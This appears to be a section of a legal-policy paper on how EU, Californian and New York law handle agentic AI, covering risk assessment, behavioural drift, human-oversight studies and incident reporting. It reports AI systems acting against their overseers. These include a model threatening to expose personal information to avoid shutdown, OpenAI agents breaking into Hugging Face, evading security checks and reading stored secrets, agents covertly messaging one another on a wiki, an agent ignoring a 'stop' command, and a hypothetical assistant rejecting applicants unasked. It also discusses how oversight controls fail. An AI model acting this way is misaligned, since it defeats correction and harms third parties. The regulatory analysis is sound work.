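Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, argues that better documents cannot solve the problem because the Act's method of assessing risk fails for sufficiently general agents. In Faroldi's account, product-style risk assessment requires a stable purpose that narrows down what the system might do, a bounded set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity can be estimated. Faroldi claims that general agents meet none of these requirements.

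Providers have trouble stating an agent's intended purpose because people value an agent for doing whatever they need. "Helping users" is accurate but rules nothing out, so an assessor has nowhere to start. The provider could name a specific task, such as "managing calendars", to give the assessor something to work with, but that would misdescribe the product. Faroldi finds some support for this argument in the Act itself, whose rules for general-purpose models do not require an intended purpose.

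Misuse can be hard to foresee with an agent, because it can combine actions into sequences that no developer anticipated. Faroldi contrasts agents with coffee machines, which people can misuse in only a few ways. He also cites an Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe in more detail. In a simulated company, Claude had a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to disclose unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown.

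Assessments of probability and severity can fail because an agent's actions can change the odds of harm and cause kinds of harm that nobody had listed. The office assistant might ask an applicant's current boss for a reference, revealing that the applicant wants to leave. Faroldi concludes that these failures are conceptual, so better data or more careful testing will not fix them.

The argument about purpose is persuasive for an assistant that "handles any office task", but lawmakers can make the provider choose between a narrower product and heavier duties, roughly as paragraph 12 does. A provider that chooses the heavier duties still faces the difficulty Faroldi describes, because it must assess a product with no clear limits.

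His argument about misuse is too weak to support his conclusion. Foreseeability in law usually concerns the kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about, so a harm can be foreseeable even though nobody can list every sequence of actions. A provider can expect an assistant with this goal to sort people, even if the provider cannot predict the criteria. Once Anthropic had published the blackmail result, other companies could test for similar behaviour.

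Faroldi's argument about probability is stronger. Agents acted against real targets far more often in the British test than in the runs Anthropic first reviewed. Because the set-ups differed, neither rate helps much in predicting what an assistant would do in an office.

Faroldi accepts that risk assessment can work for agents in closed settings, such as a coding agent confined to a sandbox. He proposes to measure the risk of a particular agent in a particular environment, not of the agent alone. One measure is the expected gap between what an ideally aligned agent would achieve and what the actual agent achieves. The other adds up violations of set constraints, weighted by their probability. With a weight for seriousness as well, it could be written as

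R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

where p is the probability that the agent breaks a constraint and s is how serious the breach is. Suppose the assistant ranks applicants unasked in 3% of test runs, with seriousness 10, and contacts an applicant's employer in 0.2%, with seriousness 50. Its risk score is 0.03 × 10 + 0.002 × 50, or 0.4. The numbers are invented, but this method would count the unasked ranking directly, whatever the provider's documents contain. It works only if the test runs resemble the ones the assistant will have in real offices. For general agents, where they may not, Faroldi proposes addressing legal norms to the agent itself.

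Hacker and Holweg are more confident in existing law. They argue that agents' risks do not generally differ in substance from those of other AI systems, and that the Act already contains a clear mandate to regulate them. They say providers should have to meet higher thresholds to show that agents are trustworthy, because agents act with more autonomy. But they concede that if an agent pursues a purpose nobody anticipated, the data its provider used may no longer be representative or complete enough. For example, a provider that checked the assistant's data for drafting emails may never have checked whether the assistant marks down older applicants. Hacker and Holweg also consider new duties for "GPAI agents", general-purpose agents that other firms build on, but give reasons for caution. Their defence of existing law is strongest where a person has clearly chosen the high-risk use.

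### When behaviour drifts after the sale

An agent may also change gradually. Suppose the firm does sell the assistant for recruitment, but only to check whether applicants hold the required qualifications, and the assistant passes its conformity assessment. The assistant keeps a memory between sessions, and after a manager praises one shortlist, it starts ranking applicants for every vacancy and giving more weight to attributes the last successful candidate had.

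Under Article 3(23), a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the conformity assessment is a substantial modification only if it also affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. An ordinary office assistant that never had a conformity assessment has no baseline for judging such a change.

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. Choosing from a documented set of tools, or learning from context within a session, is not a modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. Updating the model's internal parameters on customers' data may be a modification if the assessment did not cover it. The most difficult kind, which includes the recruitment assistant's case, is emergent drift, in which the agent finds new ways to use its tools, builds up memories that change how it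 works, or combines tools to go beyond its documented uses.

The definition refers to a change in the system and does not require that a person decided on it, so drift could in principle qualify. But the concept comes from EU product law, which is generally designed for discrete changes. Nannini and colleagues explain that, under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a software change creates a new product when three conditions are all met: the change alters the original functions or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service. Whoever carried out the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties. An assistant that changes through its own memory may never go through a new release, and nobody carried out the change. Nannini and colleagues call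 this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

Their conclusion that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot comply holds whether or not a modification has taken place. If the provider cannot tell whether the assistant still behaves as it did in the assessment, it cannot show that it meets the requirements on accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring. They recommend keeping dated snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassessing it when the difference passes a set threshold.

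This reasoning seems sound, but the claim that the requirements are already binding predates the postponement of the high-risk duties. Providers also lack much of the technical guidance they would need. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published.

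### Can an agent turn its deployer into a provider?

Article 25(1) transfers a provider's duties to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. The third case matters most for the office assistant if its documents exclude hiring.

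If the manager types "rank these applicants", the employer has redirected the assistant and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. "Fill the vacancy" probably has the same effect, because the manager chose to use the assistant for hiring, and filling one post from sixty applications requires choosing among them. Hacker and Holweg treat the deployer's purpose as the relevant one in such cases, and would make the deployer a provider when it uses a general agent in a high-risk setting.

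Now suppose the manager types only "clear my inbox", and the assistant finds the applications there, ranks them and rejects most of the applicants. The employer never decided to use it for hiring, and the assistant cannot take on a provider's duties because it is not a legal person. On the natural reading of Article 25, nobody has changed the intended purpose, so nobody has a provider's duties for a high-risk system, even though the assistant ranked the applicants. Discrimination and data protection law would still apply to the employer.

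Article 25 could reasonably apply once the manager discovers the ranking and relies on it, because a person has then chosen the use. This gives employers a reason not to review their assistants' work, since doing so may bring duties that a less careful employer avoids. Authorities could reduce the problem by asking what the employer should have noticed, though Article 25 does not clearly provide for that.

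An employer that becomes a provider this way would struggle to comply, because it would have to document training data it has never seen and assess a system it did not build. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that Article 25(2), as amended in 2026, requires the original provider to help by supplying technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one.

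The exclusion that keeps the office assistant out of the high-risk category can therefore also release its seller from helping the employer. That is fair when an employer knowingly ignores the exclusion, but less fair when the assistant began the excluded use on its own. Nannini and colleagues advise sellers of general-purpose agent platforms who want to exclude high-risk uses to do so technically as well as by contract. Blocking an assistant from opening job applications is much more likely to stop it from ranking them than a prohibition in its manual. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle whether a deployer's role can change without any choice by the deployer.

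## Can a deployer oversee an agent that acts faster than people can follow?

A deployer can limit what a fast agent may do, check its most consequential actions and shut it down, but cannot follow every step. The AI Act does not require that, but it does assume that an assigned person can understand what a system is doing in time to intervene, and agents often act too fast for this.

The Act's oversight duties cover only high-risk systems. If the software firm sells its office assistant for recruitment, a high-risk use, both the firm and the employer that uses the assistant will have oversight duties once the postponed high-risk rules apply.

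### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the firm must design the assistant so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the assistant's risks, autonomy and setting. The firm can build measures into the assistant, such as holding every rejection email until a recruiter confirms it. It can also specify measures for the employer to carry out, such as a daily check of the shortlists.

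The finished product must enable the assigned people, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do several things. They must be able to understand the assistant's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the assistant's output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

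Under Article 26, the employer has the same duties as for the CV scorer: competent overseers, monitoring, suspension and logs. The duty to keep logs covers only those under the employer's control, so it may not cover logs of what an agent does through other companies' tools. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, argue that an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and procedures to follow. They point out that an overseer may see only the final output when the decisive event was an earlier tool call, and that another company may hold that call's log.

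### Must the deployer use the provider's measures?

Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between the two articles. On their reading, the provider must design for oversight and tell the deployer how to carry it out, but the deployer is not obliged to. They think the employer's general duty to follow the instructions for use does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. They read the monitoring duty as requiring the employer only to observe passively and to suspend use when a risk arises.

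The text of Article 26 is stricter than that. Paragraph 1 requires the deployer to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that it follows the instructions, and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures. If the firm's instructions require a recruiter to approve each rejection, an employer that turns approval off is not using the assistant as instructed. Paragraph 3, as published by the European Commission, preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". Protecting that freedom would make little sense if the employer could ignore the measures.

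So where the instructions are specific, the employer probably does have to carry them out. Gardhouse and colleagues have a stronger case where the instructions are vague. An instruction to "ensure suitable human supervision" leaves nearly everything to the employer, which could also argue that an expensive measure was not "appropriate". The Commission planned guidelines on provider and deployer duties for 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and these could settle the point.

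The stricter reading also has a drawback. Because the provider writes the instructions, it can easily prescribe oversight that no employer could perform, such as having a person review every action.

### The arithmetic of review

An agent that takes 20 actions a minute takes 9,600 in eight hours. Spending 30 seconds reviewing each action would take 80 hours, so the deployer would need ten full-time reviewers for one agent. If the agent had to wait for a single reviewer to approve each action, it would slow to two actions a minute, a tenth of its speed.

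The employer could check a random 5% instead. That is 480 actions, or four hours' work, and it gives a 5% chance of seeing any single harmful action. Repeated mistakes are easier to find. If the agent makes the same mistake k times, the chance that at least one falls in the sample is about

1 − 0.95^k

which comes to 40% for ten mistakes and 90% for 45. Random checks are therefore a reasonable way to discover that an assistant keeps marking down older applicants, and a poor way to catch the one command that deletes a database. They also usually find the harm after it has happened.

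It would be better to review the actions that matter most. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled nearly a million actions by Anthropic customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the assistant would take about 77 irreversible actions a day, and a recruiter could review all of them in under 40 minutes. The rate may not apply to recruitment, though, because almost half of the sampled actions came from software engineering. Anthropic also counts sending an email to a customer as irreversible, so an assistant that writes to applicants all day would have a much higher share. The figure also depends on Claude's classifications, which it made one action at a time.

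A deployer who reviews actions one at a time can miss the harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, the assistant might have permission to open applicants' medical certificates and to email managers. Each step looks routine, and the harm comes from doing one after the other.

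### How people supervise agents in practice

People who use coding agents approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience. In Anthropic's autonomy study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let its coding agent, Claude Code, run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but interruptions could also rise because people who approve everything in advance have more left to interrupt.

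Users who still approve each step rarely refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97%. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

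Anthropic was making the case for its own product, which now uses the automated check by default. The testers also faced no consequences for a bad approval in the test environment, so people guarding their own systems would probably do better. Low stakes less easily explain why the testers got worse as sessions went on. A reviewer who recognises 13.6% of harmful actions and checks a random 5% of all actions would catch about 0.7% of the harmful ones.

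People who are not software professionals did better in a simpler test, but still approved much of the overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. In another group, a model reviewed the actions first and passed the doubtful ones to the participant. The model flagged all seven, and the participants approved 46% of them anyway. Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes, since many travellers would be glad for an agent to call the airport to confirm a flight. But 43% of that group let the agent read private messages.

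Overseers may not notice that they are doing badly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks did not reveal. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects. When they missed one, they usually rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%. This supports Article 26's requirement for competent overseers, although each of those groups had only six or seven people. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

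These results fit long-standing research on automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. A person overseeing an agent can approve an action with one click but usually has to work out what is wrong before refusing it. Expertise reduces the bias without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced readers from 80% to 20%. The product was simulated and 12 of its last 40 suggestions were wrong, so these figures don't show what happens in clinics.

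There is also evidence that supervision works. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies reporting automation bias had used online workers with no stake in the task, and that the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks similar to their own work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people supervising an agent that operates websites were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks, though they also focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page. An expert with a few important decisions to check is therefore a much better safeguard than someone with hundreds of routine prompts.

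Approval prompts are often poor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A provider can fix unclear prompts by writing "this deletes the live database" instead of showing a line of code.

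Adding prompts could make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires and found that sending every risky action to that person can be less safe than sending fewer. The result comes from a mathematical model, not an experiment on people, but it is consistent with the testers' decline after 50 prompts. The same problem could affect providers who plan to meet Article 14 with a confirmation box at every step, and any rule that relies on approval checkpoints, as Singapore's framework for agents does.

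### When a stop button is not enough

Yan recounts a case in which an agent began deleting messages from a safety researcher's real inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting. It did not stop when she told it to. A typed "stop" is more text for the model to process, so a dependable stop button has to work outside the model, by ending the program or cancelling its access to accounts. It also has to stop any copies or helper agents that the agent started.

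Gardhouse and colleagues object that a kill switch needs triggers specified in advance, which is often impossible for an agent in an unfamiliar situation. This is a good objection to automatic shut-offs, but a person can press a button for any reason, as long as they notice the problem and judge it serious enough. AISI took three days to notice what its agents were doing, and OpenAI's on-call team let its run continue despite an alarm. Both organisations could stop their agents, but were slow to do so because they did not know, or did not believe, that they needed to.

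Rollbacks have a different weakness. They need a safe state to return to, and there is none once applicants have read their rejection emails. Even a halt can do damage if it interrupts a payroll run or leaves a database half-moved. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) treats the lack of any effective repair as a separate failure from having no chance to intervene in time. A government that ordered a halt would face the same limit.

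Some actions are irreversible only because of how people designed the systems around them. PocketOS's host, Railway, changed one such design when it extended its undo window to deletions by programs. The software firm could likewise hold the assistant's outgoing emails for an hour, so that stopping the assistant would also stop the emails. But a deployer depends on other companies for many such changes. Railway was neither the provider nor the deployer of the agent that deleted the database, so Article 14 would not have required it to offer a delay even if the agent had been high-risk.

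### What algorithmic trading firms have to do

Financial regulators faced a similar problem with software that places orders faster than traders can read them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets controls for firms that trade by algorithm under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel the right ones.

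The firm must also monitor its trading in real time. The trader in charge does this alongside a risk function that does not answer to the trader, and their systems must raise alerts within five seconds of the event. The firm must be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and must test its shutdown arrangements every year.

Other controls work automatically. The firm's systems block orders outside set prices and cap each order's value and volume, and the number of messages sent. A throttle counts how often a strategy has run and, after a set number of repetitions, disables the system until a designated employee turns it back on.

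The throttle is probably the best idea to borrow. The recruitment assistant could send 20 emails outside the company and then stop until a recruiter allowed it to continue. This partly answers the objection about triggers, since employers only need to know how many emails a normal hour's work requires and don't have to foresee the particular mistake. Employers could also copy the rule on independent monitoring, because a manager who badly wants a vacancy filled is a poor judge of how the assistant is filling it.

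A fast alert is less useful if the person who receives it needs time to understand it. An agent taking 20 actions a minute will take only one or two more before an alert arrives five seconds later. If the person then needs two minutes to understand the alert, the agent will take another 40.

Numerical limits like those used in trading can't catch every harmful action by an AI agent. A computer can compare an order's price and quantity with a limit, but an email that reveals an applicant's job search to a current employer has one recipient and an ordinary length, and is harmful only because of what it says. The trading kill function also cancels only unexecuted orders. An order may wait on the market for a buyer, leaving time to cancel it, and a firm can often offset a completed trade at some cost. An email is sent at once and can't be offset in the same way.

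Trading firms also tend to have more staff for oversight than a small business with one recruiter. Even so, the EU's financial markets regulator issued a briefing in February because national authorities were supervising pre-trade controls, testing and other parts of the regime differently (ESMA, 2026).

### Limiting permissions in advance

Limits set before an agent starts do not require anyone to watch it while it runs. Nannini and colleagues call for providers to restrict an agent's privileges outside the model, so that the restriction holds whatever text the model generates. For example, an assistant told not to delete files might still delete them, but it cannot do so if it lacks the necessary credentials.

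Such limits can also spare people most of the prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%. But the protection depends on how secure the sandbox is, as the open connection in Anthropic's security tests showed.

Yan's experiment is evidence against postponing decisions about what an agent may do, but not against setting firm limits in advance. A third group of participants set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The "never" rules stopped all 31 of the overreaching actions they covered. But 81% of the group's rules were "ask", which put the decision off until the agent was running, and participants then approved two-thirds of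 the overreach that reached them. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on each action as it came up.

Firm limits can block actions that a task requires. A "never spend money" rule, for example, would have blocked the airport ride that the participants' task called for. Firm limits also can't stop an agent from misusing the permissions it has, so they do more to limit the damage it can cause than to keep it to its task. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying inside the workspace they were allowed to use. Similarly, an assistant could rank applicants to fill ten interview slots using only their files and a calendar, which it also needs for ordinary scheduling.

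The software firm could count such limits among the measures it builds in under Article 14. These limits and automated checks would not be enough on their own, because the article requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally. A workable arrangement for the recruitment assistant might combine narrow permissions, a throttle and a delay on outgoing emails with a trained recruiter who reviews a few dozen important actions a day.

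Much then depends on the assistant's default settings. Most of Yan's participants avoided committing themselves in advance, and a busy employer may well do the same. Article 26 makes the employer responsible for daily oversight, but the firm that chooses the defaults will often decide how much oversight takes place.

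## Do rules on model developers catch what rules on use miss?

An employer can narrow an AI office assistant's permissions, and the seller can choose safer defaults, but the model's developer is best placed to train out a tendency to break rules. Model-level rules don't depend on use, so they still apply when an agent takes on a task nobody chose.

The European Union, California and New York all have rules on model developers that mention loss of control. These rules cover some behaviour that use-based rules miss, but less than one might expect, because the EU's duties apply only if the model is on the market, and the two states mostly require a report only after deaths, injuries or very large losses. The attack on Hugging Face shows both limits.

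### The EU's duties and the Code of Practice

The EU's strictest model-level duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates models as such. It could therefore designate a model that was trained with less than the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations but works unusually well as an agent.

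Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out these duties in more detail and lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the "or", a developer may have lost control of a model under this definition even if it can still shut the model down.

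For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates the risk and compares it with limits set beforehand, leaving a safety margin. The tests must match the model's expected use, including the tools it will have. Outside evaluators must normally test it too. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. The developer explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, and must update that report if, for example, new tools materially change what the model can do.

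Signatories also agree to report incidents within a set time of learning that their model was involved: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights law. The five-day category is important for agents because the Act's own definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers the other kinds of harm but doesn't name cyberattacks. The Code names them, along with a model copying its own weights (the numbers that training produces) out of secure storage.

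Signing the Code doesn't give a signatory immunity. Gardhouse and colleagues say that following the Code creates a presumption of compliance, but the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### California and New York

California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Any developer of such a model must report critical safety incidents. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

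A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; engaging in "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it; or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

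This wording fits agents much better than the AI Act's definition of misuse because it describes what the model does, so nobody has to work out whether its action was a use the provider intended. California lawmakers also covered models that stay inside the company. A developer's framework must address risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight, and the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments, by default every three months.

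New York's law is nearly a copy of California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs mainly in that it sets a much shorter reporting deadline, imposes higher penalties for repeat violations and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can write further rules.

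| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| What the developer assesses | Systemic risks, including loss of control | Catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
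| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the EU figures for fines. The EU could fine a developer with €10 billion in turnover up to €300 million, so the fine for a single violation in either state would be very small by comparison.

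### Did California's law require a report on Hugging Face?

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents did at least one of the things listed in its definition of catastrophic risk, and arguably two. They evaded their developer's control, in the ordinary sense, by returning to the internet a day after OpenAI had closed the gaps it knew of. They also carried out a cyberattack, which the definition covers if there was no meaningful oversight. That is harder to say here, because OpenAI staff had seen some of the earlier activity and let the run continue.

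The known harm from this attack is too small for the developer to have to report it. A developer has to report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also has to report "loss of control" or unauthorised access to a model's weights, but only if either causes death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported an injury from this attack or losses anywhere near $1 billion.

The remaining ground for a report is deception, which doesn't have to cause any injury. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. According to TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the outside investigators found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. Inside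 OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the June alarm.

The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI, because the test was designed to elicit attacks on its exercises, not deception of OpenAI. But OpenAI could argue that evading an automated check doesn't deceive anyone, or that the agents' behaviour barely raised the chance of a catastrophe. The case that OpenAI had a duty to report seems reasonable but far from certain. If it did, and discovery is dated to 20 July, when OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents, the deadline was 4 August. New York's law would have raised the same doubts about deception, with a deadline of 23 July.

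California could also ask whether OpenAI followed its own framework when its on-call team let the run continue after the June alarm. A large developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty even if nobody is hurt. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That is less of a problem for an attack this public than for one only the developer knew about. Other states have used more general powers. TNW reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that 15 states told it to preserve documents.

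### Do EU reporting duties reach an internal model?

The amount of harm would be much less of an obstacle to requiring a report under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. When agents break into another company and obtain production credentials and private code, that looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so a report would have been due by 25 July. However, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never put on the market.

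Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the EU's reporting rules. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the Article 55 reporting duty applies to providers of models already on the market. He considers the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. A model may be most dangerous during these tests, with its filters off and its tendencies still unknown.

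*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out two ways the Act might cover an internal model. A developer might place a model on the market by building it into an AI system that it uses itself. Or "placing on the market" might be read broadly enough to include making a model available for use in the developer's own business. Recital 97 of the Act counts against both readings, because it says that the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used before their release solely for research, development and prototyping.

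Either argument could work for a model that a company's engineers use every day to write its products. Both are much weaker for a research model in a security test, a case close to the plain meaning of recital 97. The Code refers to incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, but this most naturally means the early life of a model that later goes on sale. Even if it covered more, a voluntary code couldn't extend the Act to a model the Act leaves out.

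OpenAI might still have had a duty to report for other reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and if it was on the EU market by then, OpenAI would have had to consider its involvement separately. The Code treats variants with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as versions of one model. If OpenAI made the research model by modifying a released one, it might count as a version of that model. The duty to report would then depend on technical details of how OpenAI built the research model, which is a poor basis for deciding whether a regulator hears about a break-in.

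The EU's and California's rules have different gaps. EU rules can require a report on an attack that injures nobody, but probably not when the model is internal. California's rules cover internal models, but usually not when the harm is modest. Both can therefore miss modest harm done by an internal model, which roughly describes most of the known break-ins during testing.

Küsters proposes that the Commission use the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism to clarify how developers should report incidents from testing before release. He points to aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as flights by certified aircraft. His proposal seems right, because people on the ground need as much protection from a falling prototype as from a falling airliner. They have no say in test flights, just as Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests.

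### An incident without a deadline

OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on a different case. In September it confirmed that its agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, leaving roughly 18,000 posts and passing messages to one another. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. No one has explained which duty OpenAI filed it under.

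TNW points out that none of the Code's deadlines clearly fits this case, because nobody has shown that the agents stole or damaged anything. The Code also covers "near misses", where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers must take these into account when they reassess a model, including those involving similar models from other companies. But they report near misses to the AI Office mainly as background to a serious incident. This is a considerable weakness in regulating agents, because a harmless escape may be the best warning a developer gets.

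Reporting duties also depend on the developer noticing the incident. Outside researchers found the wiki, and one of Anthropic's break-ins went undetected for about seven months. New York's deadline can start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't formally decided that one has. This makes it harder to delay a report by postponing the decision, but it doesn't help if nobody is reading the transcripts.

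### What the Code asks developers to do about agents

The Code is more thorough about assessing loss of control than about preventing it. The possible sources of risk it lists closely resemble the 2026 incidents. They include evading human oversight, "colluding" with other AI models, and "lawlessness", meaning that a model acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person would have in its position.

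The Code requires "appropriate" safety measures and gives eight examples. Only one mentions agents: "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. This is also the only safety measure the Commission cites when it explains how the Code deals with agents. None of the eight examples is a limit on an agent's permissions, a cap on how many actions it can take, or a way to stop every copy of it.

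Some of the other examples would help. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or defend against a model that tries to subvert its safeguards. The Code also has a separate set of security measures, and it counts AI models among the insiders who might steal a model's weights. But those measures protect the developer's property and would have done little for Hugging Face.

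The state laws are even vaguer. California and New York both make "loss of control" a ground for reporting, but neither defines it. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* warns that policymakers are being asked to act without an "actionable, shared understanding" of the term. A developer could reasonably take it to mean that nobody can shut the model down. On that reading, none of the 2026 incidents would count as loss of control, even if one had injured somebody.

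### What the firm building the agent can find out

Suppose the software firm builds its recruitment assistant on a model licensed from a large developer. To manage the assistant's risks as the Act requires, the firm needs to know how often the model exceeds its instructions when a task is blocked, and which safeguards reduce that. The developer, not the firm, has the training records and test results.

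Gardhouse and colleagues describe this as an imbalance in both directions. System providers know the workplace where a model will be used, but they depend on the developer's assurances about how it behaves and where it fails. The developer, in turn, can't fully anticipate risks that arise only once somebody connects the model to particular tools there.

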